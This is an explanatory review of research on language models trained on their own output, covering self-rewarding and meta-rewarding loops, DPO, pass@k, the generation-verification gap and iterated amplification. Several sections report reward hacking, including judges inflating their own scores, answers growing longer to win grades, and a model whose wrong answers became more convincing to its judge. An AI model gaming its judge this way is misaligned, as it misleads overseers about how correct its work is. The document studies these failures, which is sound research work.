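# Why language models that train on their own output stop improving or get worse

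## How a self-improvement loop works

A self-improvement loop trains a language model on text that the model itself has produced. The model answers a set of questions, a check then scores or filters the answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those that scored well or passed the filter. The trained model then answers the questions again, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle is a round, which papers also call an iteration or a generation.

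Interest in such loops comes from the cost and limits of human supervision. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) argue that expert-written training data is expensive and hard to scale, and that human feedback may carry too little information once a model approaches its supervisors' level. They define self-improvement as repeated improvement without ongoing human annotation. Under this definition, a loop can include components other than the model itself, such as a separate reward model, a test suite or even a teacher model, as long as it runs automatically.

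The line of work began in 2022 with the Self-Taught Reasoner (*STaR*), in which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues trained a language model on its own worked solutions that reached the known answer. Gulcehre and colleagues followed in 2023 with Reinforced Self-Training (ReST). *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) describes how ReST generates a large dataset in one step, trains on it in several more, and then repeats the cycle.

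### One round

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine a probability for every possible next token, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore yield many different answers, some right and some wrong. The loop depends on these differences because checking the answers can't separate better ones from worse ones if they are all alike.

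STaR used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. For each question, the model wrote out some reasoning and then an answer. A program compared the answer with the known one and discarded the reasoning if the answer was wrong. Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J on the remaining reasoning and used the trained model to write the reasoning for the next round. They started every training run from the original model, not the previous round's, to avoid overfitting (fitting a small training set too closely). Other loops keep training the latest model, so its changes accumulate.

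### From scores to new weights

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in an example, given the tokens before it.

In rejection sampling, the model generates many answers to each question, a judge scores them, and the model is fine-tuned on the highest-scoring ones. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more answers per question. The selection rule affects which questions stay in the training data. In Lambert's example of five questions with four answers each, keeping the best answer to each question retains all five questions, but keeping the five best answers overall retains two answers to the third question and none to the fifth, where the best score was only 0.6. A loop that uses the second rule drifts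 towards questions the model already handles well.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs. For each question it takes a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. If $P(y)$ is the probability of an answer under the model in training, and $Q(y)$ its probability under a frozen reference copy, then $g(y) = \log P(y) - \log Q(y)$ measures how far training has moved that answer. Training minimizes

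$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_c) - g(y_r)\,]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss depends only on how probable the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one, and it falls as the preferred answer becomes relatively more probable. Lambert points out that the probabilities of both answers often fall, with the rejected answer's falling further. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to responses outside the training data.

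Reinforcement learning uses the scores directly to update the model. REINFORCE samples an answer, scores it and subtracts a baseline, such as the average score in the batch. The update makes the answer more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to one question and compares each score with the group's average. When every answer in the group gets the same score, the differences are all zero, so the model learns nothing about that question from their scores.

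Any of these methods can move a model too far from where it started. The usual measure of the distance is the KL divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

with $P$ for the trained model and $Q$ for the reference. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If the reference gave two answers even odds and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37. Developers often subtract $\beta$ times this quantity from the judge's score as a penalty for straying, though *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work leaves the penalty out.

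With the penalty in place, the best attainable model has a simple form, which Lambert derives:

$$P^*(y) = \frac{Q(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} Q(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

where $r$ is the judge's score and the sum, which runs over all possible answers to the question, makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: take the old probabilities, multiply up the answers that scored well, and rescale. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0, $\beta$ is 1, and the model starts with a 20% chance of being right. If each round takes the previous round's model as its reference, the chance rises to 40%, 65%, 83%, 93% and 97% over five rounds. The gains shrink although nothing has gone wrong, because less and less remains to be gained. A question that the model has no chance of answering stays at zero however many rounds follow. The same arithmetic carries a mistake upwards at the same rate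 if the judge scores the mistake as correct.

The penalty also restrains a loop less than it appears to. When each round's penalty is measured from the latest model, two rounds at a $\beta$ of 1 end exactly where one round at a $\beta$ of 0.5 would. Real training uses a limited number of samples and only approximates this ideal, but the formula accounts for much of the experimental results.

### Measures

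Accuracy in these experiments usually means pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Its companion, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. The standard way to estimate it comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021): draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

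The fraction is the share of possible draws of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 answers are correct, which gives a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@10 of about 0.94.

At large $k$, pass@k reflects useful variety in a model's answers. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each question, while another always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten tries per question, the first model solves nearly all of them, while the second still solves only half. A loop can turn the first model into something like the second, and can even raise pass@1 in the process. *Beyond Human Data* (2023), which scaled up a version of ReST on mathematics and code, lists a related limitation, that large gains in pass@1 may still leave a gap to pass@k.

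For open-ended tasks, which have no single correct answer, researchers report a win rate, the share of questions on which a judge ranks the model's answer above a rival's. An even match gives 50%. The win rate also depends on the judge. According to Lambert, GPT-4 as a judge is known to favour long answers and answers that resemble its own.

### Who or what does the judging

The simplest judge is a list of known answers. Checking against it takes little compute and the results are hard to dispute, but it covers only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number passes. In some fields a program can check more than that. A test suite runs the code, and a proof checker goes through every line of a formal proof.

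Other loops use the model as its own judge. The model can score its answers, as in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. It can also answer the same question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) attributes this approach to Huang and colleagues, who used no labelled data. Or the model can criticize and revise its answers under a list of written principles, as in Constitutional AI. In all three methods, the judgments rely only on what the model already contains and the wording of the instructions.

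In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank such checks from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided self-assessment at the bottom. They surveyed 1,250 papers and conclude that higher-ranked checks go with stronger demonstrated self-improvement. This is plausible, but it is based on a literature review rather than a controlled comparison. Formal checks exist mainly for mathematics and code, so the kind of check varies with the kind of task across those papers.

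### Iterated amplification and distillation

Four years before STaR, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a loop with a similar structure for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. It addressed in particular how to supervise work that is too difficult for a person to do or judge. One example is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, where people may be poor at judging a design as a whole and the real results take ten years to arrive.

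The proposal alternates between two steps. In the first, amplification, a person receives a question and breaks it into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost, which groups of passengers it would serve badly, and what might go wrong. Copies of the current model answer these, and the person combines the replies into an overall answer. This takes more work than asking the model once but should produce a better answer. In the second step, the model trains to give the combined answer directly, without the subquestions. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarizing the scheme, calls this step distillation. The two steps then repeat with copies of the improved model, which can handle harder subquestions. The post describes the hope that a system trained this way throughout will stay aligned with its user's interests as it grows more capable.

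The loop depends on the assumption that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues stress that the improvement may be small and the teamwork inefficient. A 10% advantage would still give the model something to learn from. To support the assumption, they point out that human organizations often outperform individuals.

Their experiments were much more modest than the proposal, using five toy problems with exact answers and a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. In one problem, the model had to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle is applied up to 63 times, and the algorithm split the job into two runs of half the length. The method solved all five problems, at worst somewhat more slowly than ordinary training on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm per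 problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. The model was always less accurate than the amplified system, as expected, since it was learning to imitate that system. By the paper's own account, these experiments don't show whether people can split up messy real tasks.

Rejection sampling has the same two steps. First, sampling thirty answers and picking the best takes more compute than sampling one, but gives a better answer if the judge is good. Fine-tuning on that answer then trains the model to produce it on the first attempt. In both schemes, progress ends once the procedure that uses more compute no longer gives better results than the one that uses less. Later work measures this difference in results before any training and calls it the generation-verification gap.

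These differences limit what the loops can show about the proposal. Most of the loops involve no person, and hardly any split questions into parts. Leaving out the splitting may matter less, since *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines amplification simply as a person answering a question with access to the model. Christiano and colleagues insist on a person because their scheme has no external measure of a good answer, so the person's decisions supply the standard. A loop with known answers has an external standard and so avoids the problem the proposal was meant to solve. A loop in which the model judges itself has neither an external standard nor a person, and the same weights produce both the answers and the judgments.

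The loops do test whether a model can learn from a somewhat better version of itself, round after round, without errors building up. Self-judged loops most resemble a late stage of the proposal. In the 2018 paper, a second trained model already imitated the person's decisions to save labour, and the person supplied fresh examples to keep it current. The paper predicts that a sufficiently capable model will also take over some of the splitting.

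### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

Papers often describe a disappointing loop as having "collapsed" or "plateaued", and these words cover several different events.

| Outcome | What happens | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Gains shrink to about zero while performance holds | Accuracy or win rate levels off |
| Degradation | Performance falls below an earlier round's, on the target task or on something else | Accuracy drops, sometimes only on tests outside the loop |
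| Reward hacking | The judge's score rises but the work gets no better | The judge's score and an outside check part ways |
| Loss of variety | Answers become more alike | pass@k at large k falls, even if pass@1 rises |
| Value drift | The model changes in what it refuses, recommends or says it cares about, although nobody aimed at this | Repeated safety and opinion tests give different results |

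Reward hacking is possible because training maximizes the judge's score, which is only a proxy for the true reward. The developer cares about the true reward, but it isn't available during training. If the proxy rises while the true reward stays the same, the model has hacked its judge without getting worse. A model can also get worse even when its judge is accurate. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin in which a model was trained with REINFORCE to write code, under a pass-or-fail reward that could be checked. The model first improved and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to a pass@1 near zero. A KL penalty did not prevent the collapse, and a better judge would not have helped.

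Training can also make a model worse at tasks it didn't train on. Lambert reports a study by Chu and colleagues of a model that followed directions through city streets. After supervised fine-tuning on compass directions such as north and east, its accuracy per step on directions such as left and right fell from 80.8% to 1.3%, a loss that a test using only compass directions would have missed. Reinforcement learning instead raised that accuracy to 91.8%. This was not a self-improvement loop, and training on a model's own answers may well do less harm.

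Variety can disappear by chance alone. If a valid method appears in 2% of a model's answers, a batch of ten answers will lack it about 82% of the time. Fine-tuning on a batch without it makes the other methods more likely and this one rarer, even though the judge would have accepted it.

Value drift can go unnoticed for a similar reason. A judge that only checks arithmetic gives the same score to a model that still refuses dangerous requests and to one that has stopped refusing them.

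## A model that grades its own answers

STaR relied on known answers, but most requests to a language model, such as writing a cover letter, have none. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model in training grade its own work instead. Usually a separate reward model does the grading, and it learns from human preferences and then stays fixed while the answering model improves. Yuan and colleagues reasoned that one model doing both jobs could get better at grading as it got better at answering, so that each round would supply better training data than the last. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe this as the first widely noted training loop that was truly recursive, and they trace the typical failure of such loops to it.

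### One model in two roles

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and on 1,630 examples of grading. Open Assistant contains people's rankings of competing answers but no written grades, so the researchers generated grades with a version of the model trained only on the 3,200 answers. They kept the grades that put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. They call the model fine-tuned on both the answers and the grading examples M1.

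A fixed chat model then wrote new prompts, and M1 sampled four answers to each. M1 also graded each answer three times, and the average was its score. An answer could earn up to five points, one each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, usefully answering its basic elements, being clear and well organized in the manner of an AI assistant, and showing expert quality with nothing superfluous. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a DPO pair, unless they tied. DPO on 3,964 such pairs turned M1 into M2, which in the same way produced 6,942 pairs for training M3.

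Small choices in this setup had large effects. With an older grading prompt, which described five levels of quality and asked the model to choose one, the early model ordered pairs of answers as people did only 26.6% of the time, compared with 65.1% with the additive prompt. When the researchers left out the 1,630 grading examples, the scores clustered at 4, and so few prompts produced a clear winner that there were only 541 usable pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. Fine-tuning on good answers alone didn't help either, since the model trained on 11,254 answers with a perfect score only matched the one fine-tuned on human answers.

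The loop also relied on an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, which compared successive checkpoints on 253 prompts to determine when to stop training.

### What else changed as the win rate rose

The main test, AlpacaEval 2, has 805 prompts. GPT-4 compares each of the model's answers with one from GPT-4 Turbo. M3 won twice as often as M1, and the model also improved at grading answers, but several other measures got worse.

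| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Judge's pairwise agreement with people | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science questions) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

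In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also preferred each successive version to the human-data baseline by a wider margin than the one before. But M3's answers were 2.3 times as long as M1's, and both people and language models tend to rate longer answers more highly. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may account for part of the gain, but they don't report a win rate adjusted for it.

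This kind of loop makes answers longer even if the judge's bias toward length is slight. The longer of two similar answers gets a slightly higher score, DPO makes the model more likely to write at that length, and the next round's candidates are longer. The longest of those has the advantage again.

The loop improved the judge slightly. Adding grading examples from the human data raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the loop added another three points. By M3 some other measures of judging had stopped rising. For instance, when the judge gave an answer full marks, people had also ranked it first in 41.5% of cases for M1, 44.3% for M2 and 43.2% for M3.

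Scores on seven of the nine standard benchmarks fell in both steps. Yuan and colleagues describe performance as roughly maintained. They point out that their training prompts had little to do with these tests, and that five of the nine measure which listed option the model assigns the highest probability, which may be a poor guide to the answers it would write. The second point is a fair defence for ARC-Challenge, but it doesn't apply to Natural Questions or GSM8K, which score what the model writes. M3 still beat the original Llama 2 on both, so the loop had reduced the gains from the seed training but not eliminated them.

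Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first is training on human data, so the model learned from its own grades only twice. They call the results preliminary and say the effect probably saturates in realistic settings. They also leave open whether reward hacking can occur.

### Grading the grades

That loop didn't train the judge directly. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) suspected that this was why such loops stop improving. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, they gave the model a third role, the meta-judge, which compares two of the model's own judgments and picks the more accurate one.

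The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller and newer model, and first fine-tuned it on Yuan's grading examples. Each of the four rounds used 5,000 new prompts. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded each answer eleven times. For each prompt, the researchers selected the answer whose eleven grades disagreed most. The meta-judge compared the eleven judgments of that answer in pairs, in both orders to reduce any preference for the one shown first. A rating method from chess turned the results into a ranking, and the best and worst judgments became a DPO pair for training the judge. The researchers also made pairs from the answers, as before.

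Wu and colleagues also limited the length of answers. They took the shortest of the answers scoring near the top as the preferred one, and the longest of those scoring near the bottom as the rejected one. A setting $\rho$ between 0 and 1 fixes how wide these two score ranges are, and at $\rho = 0$ only the scores matter. If the best answer scores 5, the worst scores 1 and $\rho$ is 0.4, answers scoring at least 3.4 count as top and those scoring at most 2.6 count as bottom.

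The rule kept average length close to 2,000 characters throughout, both with the meta-judge and in a comparison run of plain self-rewarding. The win rates here are length-controlled, meaning they estimate the result if the competing answers had been equally long.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, with meta-judge | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
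| Win rate, self-rewarding only | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Judge's agreement with people, with meta-judge | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| Judge's agreement with people, self-rewarding only | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |

In round four, plain self-rewarding nearly stopped improving, while the meta-judge version gained another four points. The timing weakens this apparent support for the hypothesis. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in rounds one and two, but the two methods were still less than a point apart after round three, and the gap opened in a round that trained only the answers. The researchers also tuned the length control separately for each method, although a stronger setting in round four raised plain self-rewarding only to 35.8%. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, the meta-judge version finished at 29.1% and plain self-rewarding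 at 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points.

The judge training stopped because the meta-judge had gone wrong. Its choices changed sharply after a single round:

| Meta-judge's choice | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The judgment with the higher score | 63.0% | 97.7% |
| The judgment listed first, when the scores were equal | 47.8% | 87.8% |
| The judgment listed first, when the scores differed | 41.1% | 56.2% |

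By round two, the meta-judge was picking the higher grade and hardly assessing accuracy. DPO then trained the judge to give higher scores, and the average rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5. Wu and colleagues measured this on answers from the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so better answers can't explain the rise. As scores approach 5, the judge has less room to separate good answers from very good ones. It preserved some distinctions by starting to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the instructions asked for whole points.

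The model's agreement with people peaked in round two and ended slightly below its starting level. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the test's human-written answers, which resemble the model's own less and less as training continues. Two tests on answers written by the original model, with GPT-4 as the reference, partly support this explanation. In one, each judge picked the best and worst of seven answers. The version with the meta-judge agreed with GPT-4 more often every round, reaching 64.5% in round four, but plain self-rewarding reached 64.4%. In the other, the judges ranked pairs of answers that GPT-4 ranked consistently. The version with the meta-judge was still ahead in round four, agreeing with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for plain self-rewarding.

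### A fall in the third round

A different kind of self-judge needs no grading prompt, because the quantity $g(y)$ from the DPO loss can serve as a score. If training on preferences has made an answer much more likely, and its $g$ is therefore high, the preferences presumably favour it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, built a loop on this idea and named it DICE. It scores each answer by

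$$\beta\, g(y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

where $g$ compares the latest model with the one from a round earlier and $|y|$ is the answer's length. The researchers chose $\alpha$ so that preferred and rejected answers had about the same average length. Without this term the preferred answers were 1,031 characters longer on average. They also mixed in some of the original preference data, to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned there.

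With DICE, the length-controlled win rate of a Llama-3 model with 8 billion weights rose from 18.20% to 25.08% and then 27.55% over two rounds, but fell to 20.61% in the third. Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, rose from 12.69% to 19.03% and 20.71%, then fell to 14.02%. The scoring rule might partly explain the drop, because it rewards movement in the same direction as the last round and so compounds any error. But Llama-3 also got worse in the third round with an ordinary grading prompt. Its win rate was 20.30% after the first round, 21.80% after the second and 16.86% after the third, which is below where it started.

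This degradation came one round past the point where Yuan's experiment ended. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that reusing the same prompts in every round caused the drop and that fresh prompts might soften it, but they didn't test this. The explanation fits the results of Wu and colleagues, who used new prompts each time and saw no drop in four rounds, though Wu's models and training settings also differed.

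### When the best and worst answers grow alike

As a model improves, its worst answer to a prompt improves along with its best, and training also makes its answers less varied. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on training pairs in a four-round self-rewarding run on Llama-3.1-8B. The difference in quality between preferred and rejected answers, both scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its initial size.

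The effect on learning follows from the gradient of the DPO loss, which sets the direction and size of each update:

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta\,[\,g(y_c)-g(y_r)\,])\big)\,\big[\nabla \log P(y_c)-\nabla \log P(y_r)\big]$$

The factor containing $\sigma$ always lies between 0 and 1, so it can't make up for a small final bracket. That bracket is the change in weights that would make the preferred answer more likely, minus the change that would make the rejected answer more likely. If the answers are paraphrases, the two changes almost cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers, so the update goes to zero as that distance does.

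This accounts for shrinking gains but accounts less well for what happened to DICE, since a vanishing update should leave a model unchanged. When the two answers are nearly equal in quality, the judge's errors may decide more of the pairs, making the remaining updates noisier. Wang and colleagues didn't measure this. The signal also hadn't vanished in their own run, where the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 5.96% to 10.99%, 15.71%, 17.08% and 19.69% over the four rounds.

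Their remedy takes the two answers from different stages of training. For the rejected answer, the original model also writes candidates, and the researchers use the lowest-scoring one from either the original or the current model. For the preferred answer, they first train a temporary next version of the model and use its best answer if it scores higher than the current model's. They then discard the temporary model. Each round involves two training runs, so two rounds take about as much computation as four ordinary ones.

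With this change Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 29.44%. Its length-controlled rate was 27.94%, against 19.92% for plain self-rewarding. Most of the gain came from the old answers. Using them without the temporary model gave 29.06% after four rounds, though the last round added less than two points. The benefit varied widely between models. The win rate of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 18.14% under self-rewarding to 35.90%, but that of Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 32.91% to 33.66%. Wang and colleagues ran the full method for two rounds, too few to show whether it removes the plateau or postpones it.

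They also tried a separate judge, AutoJ-13B, in the ordinary loop. This raised the final win rate from 19.69% to 28.94%, but the length-controlled rate, 19.59%, was no better than with the self-judge. Wu and colleagues tried an outside reward model with 34 billion weights, and after one round it gave a lower length-controlled rate than their self-judge. Like a self-judge, an outside judge that scores long answers higher evidently trains the model to write them.

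Self-rewarding training can worsen performance on unrelated tasks, as it did in Yuan's experiment, but it does not always do so. In Wang's run, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53.0% to 55.0%, and scores on three other benchmarks outside the training data held steady or improved slightly.

### What theory promises

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask why these loops don't collapse at once. They analyse a simplified loop in which an answer's score is the logarithm of its probability under the current model. This score uses no grading prompt and in effect rewards the model for answers it was already likely to give.

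With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the ideal update raises every probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales them to sum to 1. If $\beta$ is 1, the probabilities are squared before rescaling. A model that starts with 60% on one answer and 40% on another moves to 69% and 31% after one update, 84% and 16% after two, and 96% and 4% after three, even if the more likely answer is wrong.

The theorem concerns how confident the model becomes. Let $\kappa_0$ be the average, over prompts, of one divided by the starting model's probability for its own top answer. A model that gives its top answer 1% on every prompt has a $\kappa_0$ of 100. After $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each, consider the share of prompts on which the model still gives its top answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this share is at most

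$$\frac{F + S_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad F = c^{-1/2}, \qquad S_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+(nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability of a top answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest lead, on a logarithmic scale, that a top answer has over the runner-up. The term $S_T$ represents the effect of a poor start and shrinks by a constant factor with every round, while $F$ doesn't depend on the number of rounds.

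The theorem therefore gives reason to expect a plateau. Once $S_T$ is negligible, further rounds no longer help, and only more samples per round can lower the bound. Fu and colleagues make this connection, noting that experiments such as Yuan's show large early gains that then level off.

The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. Training must be able to reach the ideal updated model, the KL penalty must be weak, and $c$ and $\gamma$ must stay above zero in every round. Iteration also has a limited benefit. Because the definition of $c$ includes the starting model, $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$. The shrinking term $S_T$ is therefore never larger than the fixed term $F$, and further rounds can at most halve the one-round bound. For example, with $n = 10{,}000$, $c = 0.01$ and the largest $\kappa_0$ allowed, 100, the sum $F + S_T$ is 20.0 after one round, 13.0 after two, 10.9 after three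 and 10.3 after four.

More importantly, the theorem contains no measure of whether an answer is good. It shows that a model can become sure of its top answer, which helps if that answer is usually right.

### When the grades are wrong

*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often the grades must be right. The researchers ran three self-rewarding rounds on Llama-3.1-8B with questions about safety, and used GPT-5 as an outside judge of both the answers and the grades. When they left the model's grades unchanged, 84.8% of them agreed with GPT-5's, and answer quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2%. The researchers then corrected some grades or flipped others before training.

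With corrected grades, quality reached 95.6%. When flipping grades cut the initial agreement to 80.6%, quality rose only 0.3 points over three rounds. At 72.1% agreement, quality fell by 13.3 points, and at 17.0% it fell to 11.6%. A smaller Llama model started getting worse at a different level of agreement, so there is no single safe level.

A control run separated two possible causes by comparing a judge that changed along with the model, as in Yuan's loop, with one that stayed frozen. Both versions started with the same update on the same faulty grades. At 72.1% initial agreement, the model with the changing judge lost a further 12.8 points by round three, while the one with the frozen judge lost 0.1. Bad grades had damaged the changing judge, which then produced worse grades. Yuan and colleagues had hoped that good grades would improve the judge, which would then produce better grades.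 Zhu and colleagues show that whether the judge improves or gets worse depends on its initial accuracy. However, the flipped grades in Zhu's experiment were random, while a real judge's errors tend to follow a pattern, such as favoring longer answers.

When errors follow a pattern, the model can learn that pattern. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) ran a self-judging loop for five rounds, longer than any other experiment here. Qwen3 models answered GSM8K problems and judged their own answers without seeing the solutions, and DPO trained them to prefer accepted answers over rejected ones. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the models answer without writing out their reasoning. Zhou also checked the models' answers against the known ones, but kept the results out of training.

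On the full test set, the 4-billion-weight model accepted 71.6% of its own answers before training and 93.8% after two rounds, while its accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In a five-round run tested on 128 problems, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat. The problem came from the self-judging rather than from DPO, because when Zhou used DPO on the same data but rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed.

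This is reward hacking, and it differs from the score inflation that Wu and colleagues saw, where the judge gave the same answers higher scores over time. Zhou froze the original judge and found that it also accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers, 89% compared with 65% before training, so the errors themselves had become more convincing. A panel of three judges from other model families still accepted 55% of them, even though all three had to agree.

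The size of the problem depends on how much the model gets wrong. If $a$ is accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects, then

$$\text{acceptance} - \text{accuracy} = (1-a)f - am \le 1-a$$

A model that is right 20% of the time can overstate its success by at most 80 percentage points, and one that is right 84% of the time by at most 16. When Zhou let the 4-billion-weight model reason step by step, it started at 83.6% accuracy and overstated its success by only 8.6 points after training.

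Telling the judge to recompute the solution did little, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then made it commit to its own answer before using the one under review, which cut the figure to 1.2%. When this procedure supplied the training reward, false acceptances stayed at zero. It worked because the judge was right about 93% of the time when it solved these problems on its own. Committing first offers much less protection on problems the model can't solve.

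## Measuring why the gains stop

When a loop's accuracy levels off, the judge may no longer be able to tell good answers from bad ones, or training may not be passing the judge's choices on to the model. Accuracy scores alone can't distinguish these explanations. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates them by measuring how much a judge improves a model's answers before any training.

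### The generation-verification gap

Suppose a model gives the answer $y$ with probability $P(y)$, and a judge assigns that answer a weight $w(y)$ of zero or more. Reweighting multiplies the two and rescales:

$$P_w(y) = \frac{P(y)\,w(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\,w(y')}$$

In rejection sampling, the weight is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the weight is $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, which gives the formula Lambert derives for the best attainable model.

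Let $J(P)$ be the average true quality of the answers, which for mathematics problems is simply pass@1. The generation-verification gap is the improvement from reweighting:

$$\text{gap} = J(P_w) - J(P)$$

Researchers need the correct answers to measure the gap, but the loop itself never uses them.

A model that is already right 99% of the time can't have a gap of more than one percentage point, however good its judge. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement on that question and then averages over questions:

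$$\text{relative gap} = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \frac{J_x(P_w) - J_x(P)}{1 - J_x(P)}$$

Here $J_x$ is the chance of answering question $x$ correctly.

Training then tries to build the reweighted probabilities into the model. If the accuracy of the trained model $P_{\text{new}}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the accuracy of $P_w$, then

$$J(P_{\text{new}}) - J(P) \ge \text{gap} - \varepsilon$$

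A loop can stall because the gap has closed or because the training error is as large as the gap.

### A worked example

Reweighting can produce both saturation and loss of variety even if training is perfect and the judge never changes. Suppose every question has one correct answer, with a starting probability of 0.3, and two wrong ones, with starting probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. On half the questions, the judge gives these answers weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.2, so the correct answer gets the highest weight. On the other half, the weights are 0.6, 1 and 0.2, so the more common wrong answer gets the highest weight.

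In the first round, the chance of a correct answer becomes

$$\frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.30}{0.64} = 0.47$$

on the well-judged questions and

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.18}{0.72} = 0.25$$

on the badly judged ones. The average is 0.36, so the gap is 0.06. The next round applies the same weights to the new probabilities. If $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, pass@10 is $1-(1-p)^{10}$.

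| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1, well-judged questions | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| pass@1, badly judged questions | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| **Mean pass@1** | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| pass@10, well-judged questions | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| pass@10, badly judged questions | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| **Mean pass@10** | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

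The gains in mean pass@1 shrink from 0.06 to 0.04 and then 0.03. The ceiling for mean pass@1 is 0.50, the share of questions on which the correct answer gets the highest weight. After ten rounds, pass@1 is just under 0.50 and pass@10 has fallen to 0.52. By then the model answers the same half of the questions correctly on almost every attempt and almost never gets the others right.

### Two or three rounds

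Song and colleagues ran the loop on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion weights. These were base models, without the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Each model judged its own answers by writing a short justification and then a verdict of correct or incorrect.

The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every model size, and larger models didn't take noticeably longer. On MATH, a set of harder problems, saturation took about four rounds.

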